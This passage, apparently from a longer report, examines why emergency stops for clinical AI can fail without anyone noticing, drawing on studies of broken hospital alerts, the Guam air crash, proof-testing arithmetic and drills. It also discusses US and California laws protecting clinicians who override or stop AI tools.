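A hospital can install a good emergency stop button, train everyone to use it, and still find a year later that it no longer works. Clinicians may need the button only once a year, and a broken one looks the same as a working one until somebody presses it. By contrast, they soon notice if a patient's chart won't open, because they open charts all day.

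Suppose the nurse in the lactate example stopped the sepsis alerts in January and needs to do it again in December. Several ordinary changes could have got in her way since then:

- A redesign of the alert window moved the button into a submenu.
- The IT department tightened permissions, and temporary staff can no longer use the button.
- The on-call AI officer left, and pages still go to her old number.
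- A software update gave the gateway a new address, so the stop command never arrives.
- Nurses discovered that closing and reopening a chart hides an alert for a while, and they now teach new colleagues this trick instead of the button.

Nobody records the trick with the chart, and it leaves the AI running for everyone else.

Someone can also switch an alert off for a good reason and forget to switch it back on. Patients then go without a safeguard that staff may assume is still there.

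### Alerts that failed without anyone noticing

The closest evidence comes from *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016), which investigated four alerts that broke at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert.

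Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered the alert. New patients didn't trigger it, but the alert applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no effect at first. The number of alerts then declined slowly. Wright discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear while he was demonstrating the software. Staff fixed it the next day.

The researchers then graphed the volume of all 201 active alerts and saw that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Somebody had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by mistake, and left the values blank, so no child qualified. The manual change log had no entry for the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

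| Alert | Cause of the failure | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | More than three years | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Mistaken edit | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Graphs of alert volume |
| Reminders across the whole system | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Reports from users |
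| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | Fault in a separate drug database | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Reports from users |

The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so these failures affected far fewer patients than the numbers suggest.

Users reported the extra alerts almost at once. One two-month-old boy had reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. The missing alerts stayed missing for years. A broken stop button is more like a missing alert, because nobody sees anything wrong.

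Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, and 27 said their organization had experienced at least one such malfunction. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of them, while only nine had found any through system testing. The respondents answered an email to a professional mailing list, so they may not be typical.

Commercial software has the same problem. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University, which uses Epic's software. They confirmed four malfunctions that neither users nor analysts had noticed, and found nine other odd patterns they could not explain.

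One of the four involved an alert that analysts forgot to switch back on. If a doctor had ordered a flu vaccine, the alert reminded staff to give it before the patient went home. Analysts switched it off by hand after each flu season and had to remember to switch it on again. It stayed off for the whole of the 2011–12 and 2014–15 seasons. The analyst who normally handled it was on leave both times.

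Another alert prompted a blood cancer clinic to record patients' heights, which many chemotherapy doses depend on. It stopped firing after March 2014 because the hospital had retired the software department the alert was set up for. These departments exist mainly for scheduling and billing, and they can disappear without any visible change on the ward. A ward's stop button could fail in the same way if the hospital merged two wards in its software.

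Kassakian and colleagues also tested a statistical method that flags unusual changes in alert volume. It caught 18 of the 19 unusual patterns it could be used on, but it also flagged 44 alerts that looked normal to an expert. Such monitoring could help a hospital find broken alerts, but it can do little for a stop button that staff press once a year, because there is no normal rate of use to compare with.

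### What clinicians' comments reveal

Clinicians often know that an alert is faulty long before the people who maintain it do. Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt in Nashville therefore put smiling, neutral and frowning faces on their alerts. Clicking a face opens a comment box, and the comment goes straight to the team responsible for alerts.

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* describes an error in an alert meant to warn anesthesiologists about patients taking a certain type of antidepressant. Somebody changed the alert to appear for every adult so that it would be easier to take a screenshot, and the change went live by mistake. Complaints arrived within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours of the error. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with about 1.5 a day after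 the fix. A report through the ordinary IT help desk took much longer to reach the team.

Clinicians left 2,639 comments this way between January 2019 and June 2022, while the two organizations displayed about 47 million alerts. The study excluded predictive models because neither organization had yet built an equivalent feedback tool for them. A clinician who distrusted an AI risk score would have had to report it some other way.

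In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) reviewed 120 alerts that had each received at least ten comments from clinicians overriding them. They judged 62 of the alerts broken and another 13 in need of improvement. One alert recommended beta blockers, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol. Clinicians had responded with "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid".

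The researchers counted an alert as broken if it had appeared wrongly even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. They also ranked the alerts by how many comments each had with words or punctuation that suggested annoyance. Of the 20 highest-ranked alerts, 16 had a fault. A random selection of 20 would have included 12 or 13 faulty ones, so the ranking helped only modestly. But comments can reveal an alert that has been wrong since its launch, which a graph of its volume can't do if the volume never changes.

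Comments could also help a hospital find a broken stop. A nurse who can't find the button has no obvious place to report that, and she is probably too busy to look for one. The hospital could add "I tried to stop this" to the choices on the feedback form. Override comments may mention workarounds, such as closing the chart.

### The altitude warning at Guam

A suppression left in place after it was no longer needed contributed to a major air accident. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground about three nautical miles from Guam's airport. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died.

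The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a system at Guam that warned air traffic controllers when an airplane was too low. Controllers believed many of the warnings were false, so the FAA changed the software as a temporary solution. From February 1995, the system ignored every airplane within 54 nautical miles of the radar. It covered only a ring one mile wide beyond that, so it could not protect airplanes about to land.

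The FAA missed two chances to correct this. Its inspectors noted the change in July 1995 but listed it as "informational", so nobody had to act. In April 1996 the FAA installed new software with the same restriction. Its next inspection report, in April 1997, didn't mention the restriction. After the accident, the FAA couldn't tell investigators exactly why it had made the change.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and concluded that a working system would have warned a controller about 64 seconds before impact, long enough for the controller to alert the tower, the tower to alert the crew and the crew to avoid the ground (reproduced in FAA's *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's poorly prepared and executed approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor him. It listed the disabled warning as a contributing factor,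 along with the captain's fatigue and the airline's training.

A warning from the ground might not have saved the flight, since the captain failed to react properly to an automatic callout in the cockpit and to a challenge from his first officer. But the FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with new settings to reduce false warnings, so it could probably have restored it much earlier. Controllers then had about 18 false warnings a day, which shows that the original complaint was real.

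Chemical plants have had similar failures. In 2008 a runaway reaction caused an explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia. The US Chemical Safety Board found several failings, including that staff had bypassed safety interlocks during startup.

### Registers, timers and compensating measures

The process industries try to prevent this with the time limits and compensating measures described earlier. A compensating measure does the job of a safety device while that device is bypassed. For example, an operator might watch a pressure gauge while a colleague replaces the automatic sensor. According to Instrumentation Tools, a plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis shows that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough.

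A bypass register lists every protection that is currently off. A hospital could use one to list both its emergency stops still in force and its planned suppressions. These entries are hypothetical.

| What is off | Since | Owner | Expires | Compensating measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts on the surgical ward | Today, 2:10 a.m. | On-call AI officer | Today, 2:10 p.m. | Nurses use the paper checklist |
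| Allergy checks on the children's ward | Monday, 9 a.m. | Head of pharmacy IT | Monday, 5 p.m. | A pharmacist reviews every order |
| Flu vaccine reminder, whole hospital | April 1 | Chief pharmacist | October 1 | None needed outside flu season |

Ownership should belong to a job with a deputy, because a named person may be on leave, as in Oregon. Someone also has to remember what each alert is for. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic alert about isolating infectious patients that clinicians suddenly began overriding much more often in April 2023. The clinic's panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with the alert. Technical staff found no errors in its logic, and interviews eventually linked the increase in overrides to the end of universal masking for COVID-19.

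Control rooms also use alarm shelving, in which an operator hides an alarm for a limited time. WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*, a guide to industrial control software, explains that a shelved alarm stays active in the system and that a timer brings it back automatically. The guide distinguishes this from a separate mechanism, in which an engineer configures the software not to generate the alarm at all. A timer set for October 1 would have restored Oregon's flu reminder while the analyst was away.

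Shelving suits an alarm that works but distracts people at a busy moment. An emergency stop, however, has to latch, so when it reaches its expiry time, the software should page the owner, and then the deputy, to decide whether to restart the AI, extend the stop or retire the tool. The AI should stay off until one of them decides.

Each extension should have a new expiry time and a stated reason. If the FAA had needed to renew the restriction at Guam every 90 days, someone would have had to justify it about ten times before the accident.

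### How often to test the stop

A register shows what people have turned off on purpose, but it can't show that the stop itself has broken. Engineers use proof tests for this, which are scheduled tests of safety functions that people rarely need. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Testing* explains that the longer a system runs, the more likely it is to have a dangerous failure that nobody has detected. The usual approximation is:

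average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of undetected failures and *T* is the time between tests. A failure can begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, which is why the formula divides by two.

Suppose a hospital's stop fails unnoticed an average of once every five years, a failure rate (λ) of 0.2 a year. If the hospital tests the stop yearly, the probability that it is broken when someone needs it is 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.10. With monthly tests, the probability is 0.2 × 1/12 / 2, or about 0.008.

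| Time between tests | Probability that the stop fails when needed | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.10 | 1 in 10 |
| Three months | 0.025 | 1 in 40 |
| One month | 0.008 | 1 in 120 |

One failure in five years is only an illustration. Kassakian and colleagues reported four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months, which would mean one failure per alert about every 173 years. A stop probably fails more often, because it relies on a button, a network, a gateway, dozens of devices and somebody's permissions.

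The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, that staff repair them as soon as a test finds them, and that λ × *T* is small. It also assumes that every test reveals any failure present. Suppose the monthly test misses one failure in five, and only a full inspection every five years finds the missed ones. The probability then rises from 0.008 to about 0.11, which is slightly worse than with a thorough test once a year. A technician who presses the button from the IT office at noon is running an incomplete test of this kind, because the test can't show whether a temporary nurse has permission to press the button at night.

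Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects the hazardous sites it regulates to explain how they chose the interval between proof tests, according to its *Discipline guidance*. A hospital could use the same arithmetic to explain its own interval, at least for the equipment.

The formula fits people poorly. Unlike a valve, a nurse might behave differently when an inspector is watching. A drill also reminds her where the button is, so it changes the failure rate it is supposed to measure. People's failures tend to come in groups, too. If a ward takes on ten new nurses in the same week, all ten may be unaware of the button and unable to learn about it from each other.

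Software failures cluster too, because updates cause many of them. In Wright and colleagues' survey, 18 of the 29 officers said that an upgrade of their records software had contributed to a malfunction. Suppose a hospital updates its software four times a year and each update has a 5% chance of breaking the stop, which again means an average of one failure in five years. Four tests a year, each right after an update, would find these failures the same day. Twelve monthly tests on fixed dates would leave them hidden for about two weeks on average. A hospital should therefore test the stop after every update and show it to new staff when they arrive, as well as hold regular drills.

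### Running drills and tracking the results

In an unannounced drill, an observer could hand a nurse a card that reads "This sepsis alert is wrong. Stop it for the whole ward." and start a timer. The gateway would send a practice command to every device and record which ones received it, while the real alerts continued. The drill shouldn't begin if the nurse is busy with a sick patient.

A practice command doesn't prove that the gateway would block the AI's output. The hospital also needs an occasional real stop, at a planned time with extra staff on the ward. This would also test the fallback, including whether staff can find the paper checklist.

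| Measure | How to collect it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stop time in unannounced drills | Time from handing over the card to the last device's confirmation, on every shift | A failed drill, or slower times at night |
| Share of staff who can find the control | Ask randomly chosen staff, including temporary staff, to point to it within ten seconds | A fall since the last check, or one group that does much worse |
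| Suppressions past their expiry time | Compare the register each week with what the gateway is actually blocking | Any overdue entry, or anything off that isn't in the register |
| Workarounds found in audit | Ask staff how they get rid of a bad alert, and read the override comments | The same workaround on several wards |

A hospital should report its slowest drill as well as the average, because an average can hide the most important result. If 19 drills take one minute each and the last takes six hours because the on-call number is out of date, the median is one minute and the mean is about 19 minutes. Neither figure shows that one stop in 20 in effect failed.

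Small samples can also mislead. If 27 of 30 staff (90%) find the button, the true share could easily be from 74% to 97%. A hospital shouldn't conclude much from a change of a few percentage points between quarters. It should also be wary of an audit that finds no workarounds, since staff may be reluctant to admit to them.

None of the hospital studies described here reports a drill for stopping an AI. The nearest figure is the four hours it took to fix a real error in the anesthesia alert, which was an ordinary alert. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals monitor overrides, prepare fallback procedures and set criteria for withdrawing an AI tool. Their framework is theoretical, and they present no new patient data. A hospital that runs drills could add useful evidence by publishing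 how many it held, how long each took and which ones failed.

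## Do law and liability leave clinicians free to use the stop?

A nurse can do well in every drill and still hesitate on a real shift, when using the stop could get her disciplined or sued. The gateway may stop the AI in seconds, but any time she spends worrying about her manager's reaction adds to the stop time. Nurses' unions therefore want the law to protect clinicians who act against an AI. Hospitals and developers reply that broad protection would let staff ignore useful warnings and would prevent employers from dealing with poor care.

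The stop threshold described earlier can show what this worry does. With a paper checklist ready, stopping the sepsis alerts was better for patients when the chance of a fault exceeded 20%. Suppose the nurse also expects trouble if the stop proves needless, and let *D* be how heavily that weighs on her, on the same scale as the harms to patients. She will then stop the AI only when

p > (C + D) / (C + D + H)

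If *C* is 1, *H* is 4 and *D* is 3, her threshold rises to 50%. The three alerts in the lactate example implied about a 35% chance of a fault, so she would leave the software running.

### How common is the problem?

In October 2025 Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts told a Senate hearing about nurses who can't override clinical software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away", according to MeriTalk. He also spoke of health workers punished for disagreeing with an algorithm. Markey was passing on what workers had told him, and MeriTalk's article doesn't name a hospital or give figures. Adam Hart's dispute in Nevada is a more specific case of pressure to follow an alert, but he didn't ask anyone's permission before refusing. Nobody appears to have counted how many hospitals require a supervisor's approval for an override.

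In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32.3%) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 44%. This concern may fade with experience. In a British study, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with a chest X-ray tool at first but soon became comfortable doing so. Radiologists are specialists in interpreting scans, though, and a temporary nurse who stops an AI for a whole ward may feel much less secure.

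### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) is a bill that Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate with Senator Richard Blumenthal on October 9, 2025. It covers AI that supports clinical decisions, including software based on clinical guidelines, and defines an override as "making a decision contrary to such output".

The bill would require employers to have a policy that lets health professionals override an output "in a timely manner" if they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. It sets no specific time limit, but an override that required a nurse to find a supervisor three floors away would probably not be timely. Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override.

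The bill forbids employers from punishing a professional for an override that meets these conditions. Punishment includes dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations, and workers could also sue.

For complaints to the department, the bill takes its burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. Under that law, the worker has to show only that the protected act contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

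Hospitals would also have to prohibit the sharing of override data that could identify a professional. There are two exceptions:

- The hospital may share the data when it tells a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in the patient's care.
- The prohibition does not apply in a civil, criminal or administrative case involving malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law.

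Under the second exception, a nurse's overrides could still be used as evidence against her in a malpractice case. The bill also does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether someone who reviews an override could give the nurse's name to her manager.

Each employer would need an AI committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. It would meet at least quarterly to review how the policies were working and suggest improvements. It would have no role in individual overrides, so it would not slow them down.

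The bill does not clearly give anyone the right to switch a system off. In the lactate example, it would probably protect the nurse's decisions that went against three alerts. But her stop also blocked future alerts for the other 21 patients on the ward, and the software had not yet produced any output about them for her to contradict. A court might stretch the definition to cover this, but she couldn't count on that when she stopped the system.

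The bill's whistleblower section gives somewhat broader protection, forbidding retaliation against a worker who seeks "assistance or intervention" from the employer over a concern about the AI. A nurse who phoned the on-call officer to ask for a stop would therefore be more clearly protected than one who pressed the button herself, although pressing the button is faster.

The bill states that it does not protect clinicians against malpractice or negligence claims over care provided through an override.

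LegiScan's *US SB2997* shows no action since the bill went to the Senate health committee on the day Markey introduced it, and all three sponsors are Democrats. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. The committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, has since released his own draft health AI bill. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the draft mainly concerns how federal agencies review AI products and how those products are paid for.

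### California's two bills

California came closer to protecting clinicians. Its legislature passed two bills on clinical judgment and AI in 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other on September 30.

AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that health facilities, clinics and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgment whenever AI informs a patient's care. AI may not independently perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals. The Medical Board and other professional boards can treat violations as unprofessional conduct. A hospital that required a supervisor's approval for every override might well be breaking this law, but no board or court has yet had the chance to decide.

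The vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have banned retaliation against workers for overriding or relying on clinical decision support. It would also have limited how developers and hospitals could blame clinicians in court. California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But they can still argue that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves them of liability.

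Suppose a patient suffers a $1 million loss after a doctor follows bad advice from an AI, and a jury thinks the developer is 70% at fault and the doctor 30%. If the developer proves a superseding cause, it owes nothing. AB 2575 would have removed that defense, but the developer could still have argued that the doctor shared the blame.

The California Nurses Association and the state's labor federation sponsored the bill. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" and said they catch errors every day that would otherwise reach the bedside. She accused employers of wanting machines to overrule nurses and wanting nurses to keep quiet about it. The union also argued that the companies behind an AI should not be able to scapegoat the health worker who used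 it.

The opponents included the state's hospital and medical associations and groups representing radiologists, pathologists and technology companies. Doctors' own associations opposed the bill even though it would have protected doctors too. The coalition's letter to senators, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), objected that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision. The coalition argued that if an override harmed a patient, a hospital could face liability just for responding with peer review or discipline. It also said that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility".

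Technology groups separately feared that an earlier version of the bill would cover low-risk tools such as scheduling and note-taking software, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). They also objected to a clause, later removed, that barred employers from using technology to "replace or limit" professional judgment, pointing out that AI which finds tumors on scans already replaces part of a radiologist's judgment.

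"Unrestrained" looks like an exaggeration. The amendments the committee proposed in April banned only retaliation "based solely" on an override or on relying on the AI, and kept clinicians' ordinary duty to meet the standard of care. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who dismissed a correct alert without looking at the patient. But the opponents' concern about uncertainty was reasonable, because the hospital might not know whether its discipline was lawful until somebody ruled on the quality of her decision.

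The governor raised similar problems. Holland & Knight report that he found the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. The committee had proposed the "solely based on" wording to address opponents' concerns, but it protected nurses only weakly, because an employer could defeat a complaint by pointing to a second reason, such as lateness. The federal bill's "contributed to" standard avoids this problem, but employers would like it even less.

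In his message, Newsom did not discuss the clause about superseding causes, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). His view of that clause is therefore unknown. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the labor federation, welcomed the AI bills he signed but said there was still work to do on health care (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026).

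Another new law, SB 947, may help a little from July 2027 by preventing employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone on the basis of software output alone. If a hospital's software flagged a nurse for stopping the AI too often, a manager would need other evidence before disciplining or dismissing the nurse.

### Both choices can lead to a lawsuit

A malpractice claim generally requires proof that the clinician owed the patient a duty, breached it and thereby caused an injury. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

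Lawyers were using ordinary safety prompts against doctors who overrode them before AI became common. Relias Media's *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* describes how a patient's lawyer can present an emergency physician as a rogue who ignored the hospital's safety rules. The defense replies that prompts are guidelines, and that the jury should consider what the doctor knew at the time rather than reason from the outcome. This argument is much easier to make if the doctor recorded the reason for the override. Otherwise the doctor may have to reconstruct it months or years later, and the explanation can look self-serving.

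A ward stop button creates similar risks. This table shows how a lawyer might use either choice against the nurse in the lactate example.

| What she does | What goes wrong | The patient's lawyer | Her lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | The AI was sound, and a patient's sepsis goes unnoticed | She switched off a safeguard for 24 patients without knowing of any fault | She had three alerts for comfortable patients, and the ward started its checklist |
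| Leaves the AI on | The AI was faulty, and a patient gets fluids he did not need | She doubted the alerts, and the button was right in front of her | False alerts are common, and hospital rules required her to respond |

A prominent button therefore has a legal cost for clinicians. Without one, nobody could ask why she didn't press it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Until courts decide more such cases, the best evidence on how they might rule comes from experiments with mock jurors.

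### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) had participants read one of four versions of a case in which a doctor consulted the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed the advice or chose the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

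The analysis included 1,202 American adults, who could serve on a jury, and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. It also included 1,358 other German adults for comparison. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
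|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

American adults rated doctors who went against the AI 0.42 points lower, whichever dose the patient received. Doctors who rejected both the AI's advice and standard care got the lowest rating, but it was above the midpoint of 4, so the average participant leaned towards calling their decision reasonable. German physicians rated doctors who disagreed with the AI 0.76 points lower when the dose was unusual. For the standard dose the difference was 0.24, which could easily be chance.

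These results are mildly reassuring for a clinician who rejects the AI in favor of ordinary care. A nurse who stops a sepsis alert and starts a recognized checklist is more like the doctor who gave the standard dose than the one who gave an unusual dose on his own judgment. But the comparison is loose, because the experiment covered only one cancer case and participants did not hear competing experts or deliberate as a real jury would.

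Mock jurors were harsher when the AI had clearly been right. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports the results:

| What the AI did | Found the radiologist liable (brain bleed) | Found the radiologist liable (lung cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
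| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warned that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. This could matter for a nurse accused of wrongly stopping a sepsis alert system, because sepsis alerts are often false, especially at a low threshold like Michigan's. The nurse would want the jury to hear the system's false-alert rate, so the hospital should measure and record it.

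According to Penn State, a follow-up study in March 2026 used the same hypothetical case to examine the order in which radiologists work. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% after reviewing it twice, though the radiologist made the same mistake both times. The study can't predict the outcome of real cases (AJMC, 2026), but it suggests that jurors give some credit for visible care. A nurse who checked the three patients before pressing the button would therefore be better off if the record of the stop showed that she had.

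None of these experiments involved a nurse or an emergency stop. Jurors might forgive a nurse who acted quickly to protect patients, or they might blame her more because pressing the stop affected patients she had never examined.

### A rule for good-faith stops

A law written for emergency stops would have to cover the whole system, which the federal bill does not clearly do, and deal with lawsuits as well as discipline. It could have four parts:

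1. **Who it covers.** Any clinician who uses the hospital's stop control because they honestly believe, from what they have seen, that the AI may endanger patients. The belief does not have to be correct.
2. **Employment.** The employer may not punish the clinician for the stop. It may still review the stop, offer training and restart the AI.
3. **Lawsuits.** A patient harmed by the stop can sue the hospital, but can't sue the clinician personally unless the clinician was reckless or dishonest.
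4. **Remaining duties.** The clinician still has to look after their own patients and follow the fallback. The law would not excuse a nurse who stopped the alerts and then ignored a patient who was getting worse.

This would answer part of Newsom's objection. A labor official would need to decide whether the nurse was honest about what she saw, which takes less medical knowledge than deciding whether she met a clinical standard. The automatic record of the alerts on her screen would help.

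The law should also protect a clinician who honestly decides to leave the AI running. Let *F* be how heavily she fears blame for failing to stop a faulty AI. Her threshold is then

p > (C + D) / (C + D + H + F)

If the law removes *D* but leaves *F* at 4, her threshold falls to 1/9, or about 11%, and she will stop the AI too readily. If it removes both, her threshold returns to 20%, which is best for patients. AB 2575 took a similar approach by protecting workers who relied on the AI as well as those who overrode it.

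Critics could object that good faith is hard to disprove, because a clinician who stops an AI over an annoying alert can always claim to have been worried about patients. A hospital could challenge that claim if the same person repeatedly stopped an AI that reviewers found to be sound, but the hospital would probably have to tolerate the first few stops.

Moving liability to the hospital could also backfire. The hospital might prepare a better fallback to reduce the harm from needless stops, but it might instead make the stop button harder to find. The law would have to forbid that, and regulators would have to check that hospitals comply. The law would also need to state who pays when the clinician is an independent doctor rather than a hospital employee.

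The strongest case against broad immunity involves devices that control treatment. Someone who stops an infusion without arranging for a colleague to take over has made a serious clinical mistake, even if their concern was honest. For these devices, the law could protect only stops that follow the hospital's handover procedure or are made when following it would clearly have been more dangerous.

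It is also uncertain how much a new law would change behavior, since nurses may not know about it or may not trust their employers to obey it. Researchers could test this in the simulated ward described earlier by telling half the nurses beforehand that they had legal protection. If those nurses stopped more faulty systems than the others did, without stopping many more sound ones, legislators would have a much stronger case for such a law than they had in 2026.

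A hospital can adopt the employment part without waiting for legislators, through its own policy or a contract with its nurses' union. It can also promise to pay a clinician's legal costs and any damages after a good-faith stop. But it can't prevent a patient from suing the clinician, who might still spend a year or more as a defendant.
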